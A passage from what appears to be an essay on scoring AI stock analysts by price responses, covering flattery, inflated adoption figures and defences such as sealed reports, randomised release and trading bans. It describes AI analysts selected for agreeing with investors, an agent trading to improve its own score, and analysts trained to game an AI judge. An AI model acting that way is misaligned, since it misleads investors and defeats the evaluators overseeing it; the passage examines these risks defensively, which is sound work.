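Shared errors can make a majority of models much less reliable. If each of ten models has a 10 percent chance of misreading a passage, and their errors are independent, a majority will be wrong about once in 7,000 passages. If they always make the same errors, the majority will be wrong once in ten. Real models are somewhere in between, but investors' choices are concentrated. ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, both built on OpenAI's models, have 74 percent of the US chatbot market, according to a 2025 estimate that Cheng and colleagues cite.

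It is also easier to raise k by accident when the readers are models. A developer who trains an AI analyst on price responses may, without anyone knowing, end up with phrasing that popular models interpret too favourably, even if a careful person would find it unremarkable. I don't know of a study that has measured this effect in share prices, so any estimate of its size would be a guess.

### Inflating adoption

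Flattery is probably the easiest way to win clients without doing better analysis. If an investor's own opinions about shares are right 55 percent of the time, an AI analyst that always agrees with the investor is also right 55 percent of the time. A better analyst, whose judgments are independent of the investor's and right 58 percent of the time, will disagree with the investor on about half of all calls. After 50 calls, the difference between the two analysts' measured accuracy has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, much larger than the true gap of 3 points, so the investor will notice the disagreements long before the extra accuracy.

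If clients are more likely to praise or renew a tool that agrees with them, a developer who trains on their ratings, or just keeps the version with the best renewal rate, selects for agreement even without intending to. Professional investors may be harder to flatter, but the Chinese analyst competition suggests that their votes can also reward things other than good advice.

Default settings can inflate adoption figures with even less effort. If a broker's app shows an AI summary at the top of every share page, every customer who checks a price counts as a reader. A better measure is how many people turn the tool on when it is off by default, but this will miss some who would have liked it and never found the setting.

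Usage counts are even easier to inflate. A client whose software requests a new report on each of 500 companies every hour generates 12,000 reports a day, possibly without anyone reading them. The vendor may have added automatic updates for good reasons and then quoted the total in its advertising without meaning to mislead anyone. Creating fake accounts or paying clients to use a product, by contrast, is deliberate. Counting only separate clients who pay full price avoids most of these problems, but it leaves out the free services that many private investors use.

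### Defences and what they cost

**Scoring unpublished analysis.** The sealed reports suggested earlier can't have persuaded anyone. The owner has to commit to opening every report, or it could reveal only the successful ones, and the evaluator should choose which companies the reports cover. Sealing keeps the analysis from clients while it is useful. It also means the evaluator can't use the quick price response and has to rely on slower or noisier measures. An owner who knows a report's contents can still trade to make its predictions come true.

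**Waiting for reversal.** Manipulated prices can take months to reverse. A five-day wait would have caught less than a third of the average fall after a pseudonymous attack. After six months, the paid articles that Kogan and colleagues studied would have looked better than they did at first, and waiting a full year would have exposed them. But one-year returns are so noisy that detecting an effect of 0.3 percent would take about 88,000 reports, about 84 times as many as with a three-day window. Most AI models are also out of date after a year. A vendor's client could still hold back part of the fee for a year to make a quick fraud less profitable.

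A liquidity floor, which ignores price responses in thinly traded shares, excludes the shares that are cheapest to manipulate. But size alone doesn't prevent distortion, since the attacks Mitts studied targeted companies worth at least $2 billion. On Manifold, even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, only 37 percent of the effect of manipulation on prices had disappeared after a week. A floor also excludes obscure companies, where AI analysts may be most useful because human analysts often don't cover them. Poor AI analysis of those companies could then go unnoticed.

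**Randomised release.** If the evaluator chooses the publication time at random, the AI analyst can't time its reports to follow big news. Sealing a random half of the reports gives a further check, but raises the number needed to detect a 0.3 percent response from 1,050 to about 4,200 in total. Random timing also means that clients get some reports late, when they may be useless, and it doesn't prevent exaggeration, which works equally well on any day.

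Barring an AI system's owner from trading removes the most obvious motive for a misleading report. The ban should also cover the system itself, because an agent with a trading account and instructions to improve its score could discover that trading helps, even if its owner never considered it. A ban is hard to enforce because the owner can tip off a friend or trade through a fund with a different name. It would also exclude firms like Bridgewater, which use their own systems to manage money, and discourage honest short sellers, who pay for their research with trading profits. Requiring the owner to disclose positions would be easier, but readers would then have to decide how much to discount the report.

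Adding a process score lets a grader check the evidence and mark down a confident but poorly supported report, whatever the price did. Trade-R1's deteriorating reasoning showed why returns alone aren't enough. However, careful human checking takes hours, and an AI judge built on the same model as the analyst may share its mistakes. Developers can also train the analyst to raise its scores from the judge without improving the analysis.

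Checking individual facts isn't enough either. In November 2016 a pseudonymous article said there was "evidence" that Insulet, a maker of insulin pumps, had paid off a whistleblower. Its only evidence was that a court had agreed to seal parts of a lawsuit, from which the author inferred a settlement. Mitts points out that the article's claims were narrow enough to be literally true even if the underlying allegations were false. The shares fell by about 7 percent and recovered within four trading days. A process score would have reflected the problem only if its criteria included whether a sealed document justified such a serious accusation.
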